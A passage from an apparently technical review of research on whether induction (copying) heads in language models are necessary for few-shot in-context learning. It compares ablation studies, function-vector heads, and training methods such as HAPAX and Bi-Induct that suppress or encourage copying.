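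The first tasks used patterns the models were unlikely to know from training. In the repetition task, a string such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo" and a random string such as "Z E W F" has the label "Bar". Two similar tasks use strings like "V D D D" and "X B V B X". In the first word-pair task, a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") have one label, while a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier") have the other. The table gives accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score 50%. In the last column, the heads stayed in place but could not attend to the matching tokens.

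| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed | Matching blocked in 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, X H X H | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama, V D D D | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 | 58.9 |
| Llama, X B V B X | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 | 52.3 |
| Llama, word pairs 1 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
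| InternLM2, X H X H | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2, word pairs 1 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 83.3 |

On the two-label tasks, removing about ten copying heads lowered Llama's score by up to 31.6 percentage points, the "~32%" in the paper's abstract. Removing 3% of its heads lowered it by up to 39.8 points. Removing random heads instead lowered it by at most 5.8 and 11.6 points, respectively. InternLM2's score fell less on these tasks, but with four labels and 20 examples, removing 3% of its heads lowered it by 36 points on one set of word pairs and 26 on the other, compared with 4 and 6 for random heads.

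Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven ordinary language tasks, including sentiment analysis and yes-or-no questions about a passage. They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none, so damage that affects both equally should cancel out. In Llama, removing induction heads amounting to 1% of all heads cut this benefit by 64% on a task about whether sentences are subjective, compared with 12% for random heads. On sentiment analysis, it cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. These percentages can make a small change look large. If examples normally add 8 points, a cut of 113% puts the model about 1 point below its score without them. Hate-speech detection was an exception in Llama, where removing induction heads did not clearly do more harm than removing random ones.

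The blocking experiment tests how the heads affect performance. In the word-pair tasks, it stopped each fruit from attending to the words that had followed earlier fruits, and the final colon from attending to the labels. On most tasks, Llama lost nearly as much from blocking as from removing the heads. InternLM2 usually lost more from blocking. On the repetition task, blocking 3% of its heads lowered its score by 26.9 points, compared with 15.6 for removing them. This may be because a blocked head still spreads its attention over other tokens and adds misleading information, whereas a removed head adds only an average.

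This is good evidence that the heads contribute by attending to matching places. It is weaker evidence that they contribute by copying, because blocking attention from the colon to the labels prevents both copying a label and gathering information about the task from the labels. The top function-vector heads in GPT-J also attend mostly to the answers in the examples, so the same block would disable them.

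### What the pattern tasks measure

To tell "X H X H" from "Z E W F", a model has to detect repeated letters, which prefix-matching heads are good at. Removing these heads might stop a model from detecting the pattern even if it can still learn from examples. The word pairs are a better test because nothing repeats inside them. With ten examples, removing 1% of heads lowered Llama's score on the word pairs by only 3 to 5 points, compared with 24 to 32 on the letter strings. But removing 3% lowered its score on the word pairs by 30 to 32 points, so difficulty detecting repeats cannot be the whole explanation.

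Doan and colleagues rebuilt these tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and scored the two labels separately. With ten examples, removing the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy on items with the pattern by 53 to 77 points but raised it on items without the pattern by 3 to 38 points. The model had shifted towards the "no pattern" label rather than guessing at random. On the repetition task, accuracy fell by 77 points on the half of the items with the pattern and rose by 15 on the other half. The average loss was therefore 31 points, which is in the same range as the earlier losses.

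Some of this damage may be general. Doan and colleagues saw broken output as they removed more heads, which Crosbie and Shutova's scoring would not detect because it compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels. Removing heads is also not the only way to cause a collapse on pattern items. Silencing 250 neurons in the feedforward networks of the last layers, chosen because they become more active when the model repeats itself, lowered scores on the same items by 38 to 68 points.

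The answer in all of these pattern tasks is a label that already appears in the examples, so the results do not show that a model needs induction heads for abstractive tasks.

### Sparing the heads that do both jobs

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head a prefix-matching score and a function-vector score.

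In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both prefix-matching and function-vector scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related, as the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and the top induction heads ranked similarly on function-vector score. On average, the function-vector heads were in slightly later layers.

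The researchers used 26 tasks to find function-vector heads and 19 others to measure the effects of removal, so that they would not choose and test heads on the same tasks. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, at first taking the highest-scoring heads of each kind. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but removing function-vector heads did even more harm.

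A second version of the experiment kept the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it severely. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model they were about equal.

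The exclusion makes little difference when few heads are removed. If the two top-2% lists share no heads, removing the top 2% of induction heads removes the same heads with or without the exclusion. But a head at the 92nd percentile for prefix matching ranks about 80th out of 1,024, so removing the top 10% of induction heads without the exclusion would also remove many of the best function-vector heads. This probably explains why, without the exclusion, the two kinds of removal had increasingly similar effects as more heads were removed.

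Kapl and colleagues repeated the test with the exclusion on the same 19 tasks, using three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale. One was a standard transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, and lost more performance when many were removed. In the grown model, ten of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two early heads by duplication.

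### Whether the exclusion is fair

Some copying heads also carry a task, and leaving them on could hide part of what copying contributes. Suppose that removing the top induction heads lowers the score by 12 points, removing random heads lowers it by 2, and removing only the induction heads that are not also function-vector heads lowers it by 3. Induction heads then contribute 10 points more than random heads if the shared heads count, and only 1 point more if they don't. The other 9 points come from heads that do both jobs, and we can't tell from either experiment which job matters. The two results are best treated as rough upper and lower estimates of what copying contributes.

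The comparison with random heads may also make induction heads look less important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt do not report sparing the function-vector heads in their random removals. If they did not spare them, removing a random 20% of heads would remove about a fifth of the top function-vector heads, while the corresponding removal of induction heads included none. Equal harm from the two removals would then mean that induction heads matter somewhat more than ordinary heads.

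There are still two good reasons to take the result seriously. First, the exclusion was applied in both directions, and removing function-vector heads greatly harmed few-shot learning even though the best induction heads were still there. Second, a head that helped only by copying the right word would have a function-vector score close to zero, because averaging over prompts largely removes the particular words a head copied, so the exclusion would not spare it. I therefore think the exclusion is a fair test of whether copying alone drives few-shot learning, but it is too strict as a measure of everything that copying heads contribute.

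A more precise test would replace each shared head's output with its average output across prompts for the same task. This would keep the summary of the task but remove the particular words copied. If accuracy stayed about the same, the summary must have accounted for most of the heads' contribution to it.

Removing a whole group of heads can also mislead because it measures only their net effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models worked against the right answer, and that removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Induction heads may be mixed too, since Şahin and colleagues found some that make the correct token less likely. If helpful and harmful heads cancel out, a small net loss could conceal larger individual effects.

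### Why the two papers disagree

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier researchers gave induction heads more credit for in-context learning. Some measured the fall in loss instead of few-shot accuracy, some studied only small models, and none controlled for the correlation between the two kinds of head. Together, these reasons explain the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues quite well.

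These explanations do not account nearly as well for the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy and used larger models than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The remaining explanation is the correlation between the two kinds of head, but Crosbie and Shutova removed only 1% or 3% of heads. If the overlap was as small as in Yin and Steinhardt's models, few of the removed heads would be top function-vector heads. For the correlation to explain losses of more than 20 points in Llama-3-8B, the overlap would have to be larger, or one or two shared heads would have to matter a great deal. Either is possible, but neither paper tested these possibilities.

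The choice of tasks seems at least as important. Crosbie and Shutova asked models to choose between labels that were all in the prompt, often based on repeated letters. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over tasks such as translating words, naming people's occupations and capitalizing letters, where the right answer is often not in the prompt. Induction heads could matter a lot for the first kind of task and very little for the second, so both papers could be right about the tasks they tested. Running the pattern tasks with the function-vector heads spared would help settle this.

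### What happens to the loss

The token-loss difference gave almost the opposite result in Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters, even with the exclusion. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither removal had much more effect than removing random heads.

The drop in the token-loss difference helps to rule out the explanation that other heads took over the copying in the few-shot tasks. If they had done so completely, the difference should not have fallen. Removing the induction heads did impair the models' use of context, but this had little effect on the few-shot tasks.

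It would be a mistake to conclude that function-vector heads are unimportant for ordinary text. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with position in the text. The token-loss difference registers only the growth. Take some made-up numbers:

| | Added loss at token 50 | Added loss at token 500 | Fall in token-loss difference |
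|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads removed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Induction heads removed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Here, switching off the function-vector heads makes predictions worse at both positions, but only switching off the induction heads changes the token-loss difference. The standard model of Kapl and colleagues was somewhat similar, since function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for its predictions even late in the text. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually mattered more.

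### Heads that change jobs during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight intermediate checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

Many strong function-vector heads started as induction heads. Early in training, they scored about as high on prefix matching as the heads that remained induction heads. Their prefix-matching scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

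Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, which the model partly abandons once the better function-vector mechanism develops. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had high prefix-matching scores, so a head need not pass through that stage. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their prefix-matching scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this harder to reconcile with the ablations, in which function-vector heads with little induction behaviour mattered a great deal.

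The late appearance of function-vector heads may be partly due to how they are measured. The score is the increase in the right answer's probability, so a head could carry a task before its score shows it. If a model has not yet learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, for example, the probability of "Cairo" can't increase much, however well a head conveys "name the capital". Few heads were becoming induction heads by the time function-vector scores were high, since average prefix-matching scores had levelled off or fallen after their early rise. This makes it less surprising that no function-vector head became an induction head.

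Observing copying heads turn into function-vector heads during training cannot show that they needed to copy first. Şahin and colleagues found that a model trained to copy less still developed function-vector heads.

### Where copying heads matter most

Induction heads should matter most when the answer is simply the token that followed the match, as in many of the synthetic token sequences of *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested serial recall, the ability to repeat a list in order. Each prompt contained lists of 14 letters followed by their repetitions, and the model had to repeat the last list. The researchers measured how likely the model was to follow a recalled letter with the next letter in the list.

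For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, this probability was 0.98. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores, about 5% of the total, lowered it to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads from outside the top 300 lowered it only to 0.90. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, removing the top 50 heads lowered the probability from 0.97 to zero, while removing 50 random heads did not lower it.

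The control was less reliable when more or fewer than 50 heads were removed. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads reduced the probability to 0.46, compared with 0.54 after removing 25 induction heads. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing 100 random heads reduced it to zero. Each condition had only 50 prompts, and results varied widely between them, so the sharp contrast at 50 heads probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of removal.

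The induction scores also differ oddly between studies. Bajaj and colleagues report an average of more than 0.3 over Llama's heads, with most heads scoring about the same, but Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more. The two scores are defined almost identically, so one of them may not be measuring what it is meant to. The ranking of heads in the serial-recall study is therefore less certain, although the study evidently found some heads that matter for repeating lists.

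In a second test, the prompt was 500 random words followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B gave a probability of about 4% to the word that had followed it the first time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess among the 500. Removing 100 induction heads reduced this to 1.4%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to about 7%. Random removals usually raised the probability, perhaps because some other heads normally compete with copying. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, however, removing 100 heads of either kind nearly eliminated the preference for the word that had followed. The two Llama models had almost no such preference to begin with.

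In some models, serial recall depends on components other than attention heads. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), by much the same group, found that removing a small share of the internal channels in state-space models, which use a running memory instead of attention, caused similar losses.

Copying heads can also matter when the examples and the answer have no words in common. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* tested SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B that can read and produce speech. Each example gave a written sentence and a recording of it, and the model had to speak a new sentence. Removing the 50 heads that best matched speech tokens greatly reduced its accuracy, and so did removing the 50 that best matched text. Removing random heads did little harm. The two groups shared 25 heads. Removing the 25 found only in the speech group did about as much harm as removing all 50, while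 removing the 25 found only in the text group did less.

Literal matching is possible here even without shared words, because each speech token covers only 25 milliseconds and different words contain many of the same sounds. Slow recordings sometimes helped the model and fast ones hurt it, which the researchers suggest is because slow speech contains more repeated tokens to match. However, they did not exclude function-vector heads from the removal, and they measured the damage only on prompts with examples. Some of the removed heads may be necessary for producing speech, with or without an example to learn from.

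## Training models with copying suppressed or encouraged

Ablation shows what a trained model uses, but not what it needed during training. Copying might help a model begin to learn from examples and then become unnecessary, for instance because some copying heads turn into heads that carry a summary of the task. Removing the remaining copying heads would then do little harm, even if the model could not have developed in-context learning without copying.

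To test whether copying is a necessary step toward in-context learning, researchers have to change how the model is trained. They can make copying less useful during training and see whether in-context learning still develops, or make it more useful and see whether in-context learning improves.

### How to stop a model from learning to copy

It is hard to keep a transformer from learning to copy when copying lowers the loss. Şahin and colleagues first penalized the usual attention pattern, but the model read the same information from a neighbouring position. They then gave an attention head new random weights whenever its prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. Under this treatment, a model with 160 million parameters formed about three times as many high-scoring heads as an untreated one. When they also reset the optimizer's running averages for those heads, which help set the size of each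 update, training stalled.

They therefore changed what the loss rewards. Their method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss ignores any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same context window. The set of ignored positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

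and the loss is the average over the remaining positions $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the text "the old dog saw the old cat", with one token per word, the second "the" counts towards the loss because "saw the" is a new pair. The second "old" does not count, because "the old" has occurred before and an induction head could have predicted it. The model still receives this "old" as input and can use it to predict "cat", which counts because "old cat" is new.

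Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, one with the HAPAX loss and one with the ordinary loss. Both were trained with Pythia's settings on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The HAPAX loss excluded 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%. Training from scratch matters because models that can already learn in context, like those in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, might keep the ability.

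The method greatly reduced copying. At the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at completing repeated random strings. A control model, whose loss ignored the same number of tokens per context but at random positions, completed 93.5% of the strings after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Losing a third of the training signal therefore does not explain the drop. The HAPAX model was 86% less accurate than the ordinary model at step 5,000 and 66% less accurate at the end, so it slowly learned some copying.

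The HAPAX model did much worse on tasks whose answers are in the prompt. Accuracy at picking the first of three words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, below the 33% that random choice would give. Accuracy at finding a person's name in a sentence fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. Accuracy changed little on a few tasks, such as picking the colour out of a list that also contained animals (63.4% against 60.2%). Of the extractive tasks with a statistically significant difference, the HAPAX model was better at only one.

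### Abstractive tasks

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for the ordinary model, the HAPAX model and a stricter variant discussed below. In the last three columns, none of the examples has the same answer as the question.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter | Ordinary, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded | Stricter, target excluded |
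|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |

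On the standard test, the HAPAX model scored almost as high as the ordinary one overall (19.5% against 20.6%). With the target excluded, it scored considerably higher (22.1% against 15.1%). Şahin and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model's standard score came partly from copying answers from the examples, and that abstractive learning can develop even when copying is weak.

The first conclusion is clearly right. The ordinary model scored 23.9% on the standard test of naming the instrument a musician plays, and zero once the examples could no longer contain the answer. The second is also reasonable, but the target-excluded average probably makes the HAPAX model look better than it is, because the HAPAX loss removes the reward for copying and also rewards the model for avoiding whatever followed the current token before. A position counts toward the loss only if its pair of tokens is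 new, so copying what followed an earlier match gives the wrong token at every position that counts. In the example above, copying after the second "old" would give "dog", when the right answer is "cat".

The HAPAX model seems to have learned to avoid repeating earlier text. When Şahin and colleagues repeated passages of ordinary English, the model got worse at completing them as training went on. Several of its best prefix-matching heads also make the attended token less likely. In a few-shot prompt, such a model would tend to avoid answers it has just seen in the examples. This would lower its score on the standard test when the right answer appears in the examples, and raise its score when the experimenter has excluded that answer from them. On the instrument task, which has only four possible answers, it scored 1.4% on the standard test, far below guessing.

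The fairest comparison uses tasks where answers rarely recur, so that neither copying an answer nor avoiding one helps much. Excluding the target made almost no difference to the four tasks on word forms and meanings or to the eight translation tasks. Across these 12 tasks, the published scores average 17.3% for the HAPAX model and 13.0% for the ordinary one. Excluding the target also made little difference on capitals, where the HAPAX model scored 42.3% in both conditions and the ordinary model scored 29.6% in one and 30.7% in the other. Weakening copying did not harm abstractive learning on these tasks and may have helped it.

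A neutral version of the experiment would reward neither copying nor avoiding it. The loss would have to exclude every token whose predecessor had already occurred in the context, whether or not copying would predict that token correctly. This would remove much more of the text from the loss. In one widely used collection of web text, about 60% of tokens have already appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens, so this version might well exclude more than half of all positions.

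### No phase change, and no delay

Şahin and colleagues found that abstractive learning appeared at about the same time in both models. If copying were a necessary step, abstractive learning should have appeared late or not at all in the model that copies poorly.

The HAPAX model lacked the usual signs of the phase change. In the ordinary model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of the 128 heads rose suddenly to an early peak above 0.8 and then declined. Only one head in the HAPAX model scored that high, and prefix matching rose gradually over about 1,800 steps.

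Two more pairs of training runs clarify the order of events. In the ordinary models, the token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 around step 1,600, or roughly 3.4 billion tokens. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning these models predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones, presumably because repeats become more common as a text goes on and the models had learned not to predict them. Yet accuracy on abstractive tasks, with the target excluded, stayed below 3% in both kinds of model until step 3,000 and then rose in both.

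Abstractive learning arrived on the same schedule when copying was largely missing. This is the best evidence against the developmental reading, which treats copying as a step towards abstractive learning. That reading may seem plausible from the ordinary models alone, because copying arrives first in them and abstractive learning follows.

The results on tokens that copying cannot predict fit this account. On these tokens, the ordinary model's token-loss difference showed no sudden improvement, and the two models' curves were statistically indistinguishable. The HAPAX model had a lower loss on these tokens at both token 50 and token 500, but this is less impressive because they were the only tokens it was trained to predict. On ordinary text as a whole, it was a much worse language model, with a validation loss of 3.76 at step 5,000, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for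 the control with random positions.

### A stricter rule and a larger model

Excluding only exact matches still lets the model practice copying to some extent. The ordinary model represents near-copies, such as "National" with and without a leading space, with very similar vectors, so a head that learned to match them would learn nearly the same skill. The stricter variant therefore also excludes a token from the loss if an earlier pair was similar but not identical. Pairs count as similar if both tokens have a cosine similarity above 0.3 with their counterparts (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). This removed 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss, and accuracy on random strings ended 89% below the ordinary model's.

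Average accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to about half the ordinary model's on the standard test. This could mean that some minimum of copying is necessary after all. It could also mean that the model had lost too much of its training signal, and nobody trained a control that ignored 52.5% of tokens at random. The pattern across tasks favours the second explanation:

| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter |
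|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.7 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| Synonyms | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 29.1 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 38.9 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 | 23.4 |

Accuracy on antonyms, synonyms and most translation tasks rose as copying got weaker, the opposite of what one would expect if these tasks depended on copying. However, accuracy on antonyms and synonyms was very low in all three models, and a rise from 0.7% to 7.3% could partly reflect a change in how often a model wrongly repeats a word from the prompt. The stricter model lost almost all its accuracy on several tasks with only a few possible answers, such as sentiment, where it fell from 64.6% to zero. The ordinary model can score well on such tasks by repeating labels from the examples, so these drops are weak evidence about abstractive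 learning. The stricter model also did much worse on plurals, past tenses and capital letters, where the answer is a variant of the question. The stricter rule removes pairs of closely related tokens from the loss, so the model may have had too little training in predicting them.

Şahin and colleagues also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. The HAPAX model scored 25.2% on the standard test, against 23.0% for the ordinary model, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the target excluded. At this size, it is easier to see that the HAPAX model avoids answers that appear in the examples. On sentiment, it scored only 28.8% on the standard test but 86.7% with the target excluded. In the latter case, all five examples carry the wrong label, so a model that avoids that label will usually be right. The comparison on capitals (61.4% against 48.7%) is again more informative.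 The HAPAX model again did worse on extractive tasks, this time on every one.

### What HAPAX leaves in place

The HAPAX models could still match prefixes to some extent. One reason is that heads that attend to the previous token are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads can use their output. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer of the ordinary model, which contained a strong previous-token head, and inserted it into the same network as it was before training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This increase is too small to explain a head that scores above 0.8.

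A supporter of the developmental reading could therefore say that in-context learning needs only a little copying, and that the HAPAX model had enough. The experiment cannot rule this out, but it does rule out the stronger claim that a model needs the many strong induction heads that form during the ordinary phase change.

HAPAX also suppresses only literal copying. If a text contains "big dog" and later "large dog", the second "dog" still counts towards the loss, so training would reward a head that matched "large" with "big". Function-vector heads and heads that copy a word's meaning still developed in the HAPAX model, and removing the function-vector heads still damaged abstractive tasks more than removing the best prefix matchers. The result is evidence against the narrow claim about repeated tokens, but it provides little evidence about the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues thought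 was more important in large models.

The models could also barely translate. At 1 billion parameters, neither reached 12% accuracy on any of the eight translation tasks. They did learn something from the prompt, since accuracy on most tasks improved when the prompt had five examples instead of one. But more demanding in-context learning, which only larger models show, might still depend on copying.

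Finally, the main comparison uses only one random seed. The published margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so the HAPAX model's lead on a particular task could be partly luck. The two additional pairs of runs used different hardware and a different number format, and they stopped at 18,000 steps instead of 19,900. Abstractive learning survives in both of these pairs and in the larger pair. The conclusion that it survives requires only that the HAPAX models not be much worse, so it is safer than the claim that they are better.

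### Turning copying up as well as down

The same approach can also strengthen copying. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. They measured how sensitive each head was to a small change in the weight of each training token, and found a pattern in these measurements that picked out tokens completing a repeated phrase. They then multiplied the loss on those tokens by zero, one, two or four, and trained four new models at each setting.

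With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. With a weight of four, the heads formed earlier and scored higher, and many models had three instead of the usual one or two. This supports the idea that the reward for predicting repeated phrases produces these heads, and it shows that they can be almost completely prevented in a small model. But Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot learning, so their experiment does not show whether it depends on copying. As a side effect, suppressing the selected tokens changed how the heads responded to word endings and numbers.

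Sabry and Belz tested few-shot learning in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Their method, Bi-Induct, adds copying exercises to the training text. Each exercise is a span of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, each text sequence had a 50% chance of being preceded by an exercise, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. A second group of models received exercises with the repeated span in reverse order, and a third received a mixture of the two. All models of a given size had the same number of updates, so the exercises replaced some ordinary text. Sabry and Belz trained three models for each condition.

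They used 14 standard benchmarks with three examples per prompt, and 19 short tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection with ten examples per prompt. (One passage of the paper puts the number of examples for the benchmarks at five, but the results tables and the appendix put it at three.) The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| | Natural text only | Copying | Reversed copying | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
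| Benchmarks, 0.13B | 22.7 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Benchmarks, 0.5B | 23.6 | 23.9 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| Benchmarks, 1B | 24.2 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Short tasks, 0.13B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Short tasks, 0.5B | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Short tasks, 1B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

The exercises made almost no difference on the benchmarks. On the 19 short tasks they gave no consistent benefit, and at 1 billion parameters they clearly hurt performance. More than half of the short tasks ask the model to pick an item from a list in the prompt, and even those list tasks did not benefit from practice at copying. Accuracy at picking the first of three items fell from 69.4% to 52.4%.

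### Why more practice at copying might not help

Bi-Induct is a weaker test than these results suggest because it did not strengthen copying at every model size. The abstract's claim that the exercises reliably increased induction-head activity is roughly true of the two smaller sizes, where induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous. But at 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks than the others, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with six in the model trained on copying exercises. The largest drop in few-shot accuracy was therefore at a size where the exercises had not raised the scores.

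The smallest models, with 0.13 billion parameters, could hardly learn from examples. Their accuracy did not fall when Sabry and Belz shuffled the answers among the examples, so these models were not using the pairing of questions with answers. That leaves the middle size as the most informative, and there the exercises sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt.

The displaced text probably explains much of the harm. Perplexity on ordinary text was higher in every model that received exercises (14.9 against 14.1 at the largest size). In trials with the smallest model, the penalty was almost the same whether the span was 5, 20 or 500 tokens long, which suggests that an exercise displaced about the same amount of text regardless of its length. The reversed exercises provide a rough check because they took up the same space without rewarding ordinary copying. At 1 billion parameters, models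 given reversed exercises did about as badly (14.7%) as models given ordinary copying exercises (15.2%).

Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction head from every layer and measured the effect on the short tasks. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the one trained on natural text alone lost 19.5% of its original accuracy, while those trained with copying, reversed and mixed exercises lost 14.5%, 12.9% and 8.7%, respectively. Removing random heads lowered accuracy by at most 4%. Sabry and Belz infer that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, while the exercises produce copying that is spread over more heads and partly redundant.

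The raw losses were largest in the natural-text model at all three sizes, but the contrast is less clear after allowing for the damage from random removal. At 0.5 billion parameters, the natural-text model lost 10.4 percentage points more of its accuracy to targeted removal than to random removal, while the model with copying exercises lost 14.1 points more. The removals also did not exclude function-vector heads, so losing those may have caused some of the damage. The few-shot advantage of the largest natural-text model did not come entirely from its best induction heads. Without them, its accuracy would be about 16.1%, still higher than that of any of the other three models with all their heads.

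A built-in ability to copy can go along with much better few-shot results. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models an extra output component that points to an earlier position in the context and proposes the token found there. The final prediction is a mixture,

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's usual distribution, $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the distribution over tokens in the context, and the model chooses $\lambda$ anew at every step. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters and full attention, the component raised the score on a set of long few-shot tasks from 20.7 to 28.3. The model also relied on fewer induction heads, as one would expect if the new component had taken over some of their work.

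This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of copying either. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to how the component carries the training signal back into the network, since a model's normal output layer compresses that signal heavily. Predictions also improved on tokens that the model did not copy. The component stays in place after training, so few-shot scores could be higher because the finished model uses it to answer, rather than because copying helped the model learn anything else.

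### Weighing suppression against encouragement

Bi-Induct does not rule out the developmental reading, because ordinary text may already teach all the copying that in-context learning needs. If it does, extra practice at copying would not help even if copying were essential.

Fittschen and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They compared ordinary training with training that started from the layers of a network already trained on English, which included a working induction circuit. While only the second model had induction heads, its perplexity was up to about 30% lower. Most of this gap closed as the first model formed its own induction heads, after 15 to 30 million words, and by 100 million words the gap was about 4%. The experiment measured perplexity, not few-shot accuracy, but it shows how quickly a model can learn to copy from ordinary text. Sabry and Belz trained their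 models on billions of tokens, which gave the models ample time to learn copying without help.

Bi-Induct therefore shows at most that these models already had enough practice at copying. Suppressing copying is the right way to test whether it is necessary. That explanation does not work for HAPAX, because a model that needed what ordinary text teaches about copying should have done worse when most of it was removed. The HAPAX model did worse on extractive tasks but not on abstractive tasks, for which the claim that copying comes first was always more ambitious.

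The HAPAX result is the more persuasive of the two, but like any experiment of this kind, it shows only that a model can learn to name capitals without much copying, not that ordinary models learn it that way. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, whereas the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually as such heads were removed. The HAPAX models therefore seem to have reached a similar ability in a way that depends less on a few heads. An ordinary model may still build its few-shot learning partly out of copying heads, because it already has them by then and they are easy to reuse.

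## Prompts in which copying gives the wrong answer

An ordinary model may well reuse its copying heads when it learns from examples, but most few-shot tests cannot show this, because copying and applying a rule usually give the same answer. Suppose a prompt pairs "sing" with "sang" and "walk" with "walked", then asks about "ring". A model that copies the pattern of the most similar example and a model that knows the past tense will both answer "rang". Asking about "bring" would distinguish them, because the first model would answer "brang" and the second "brought".

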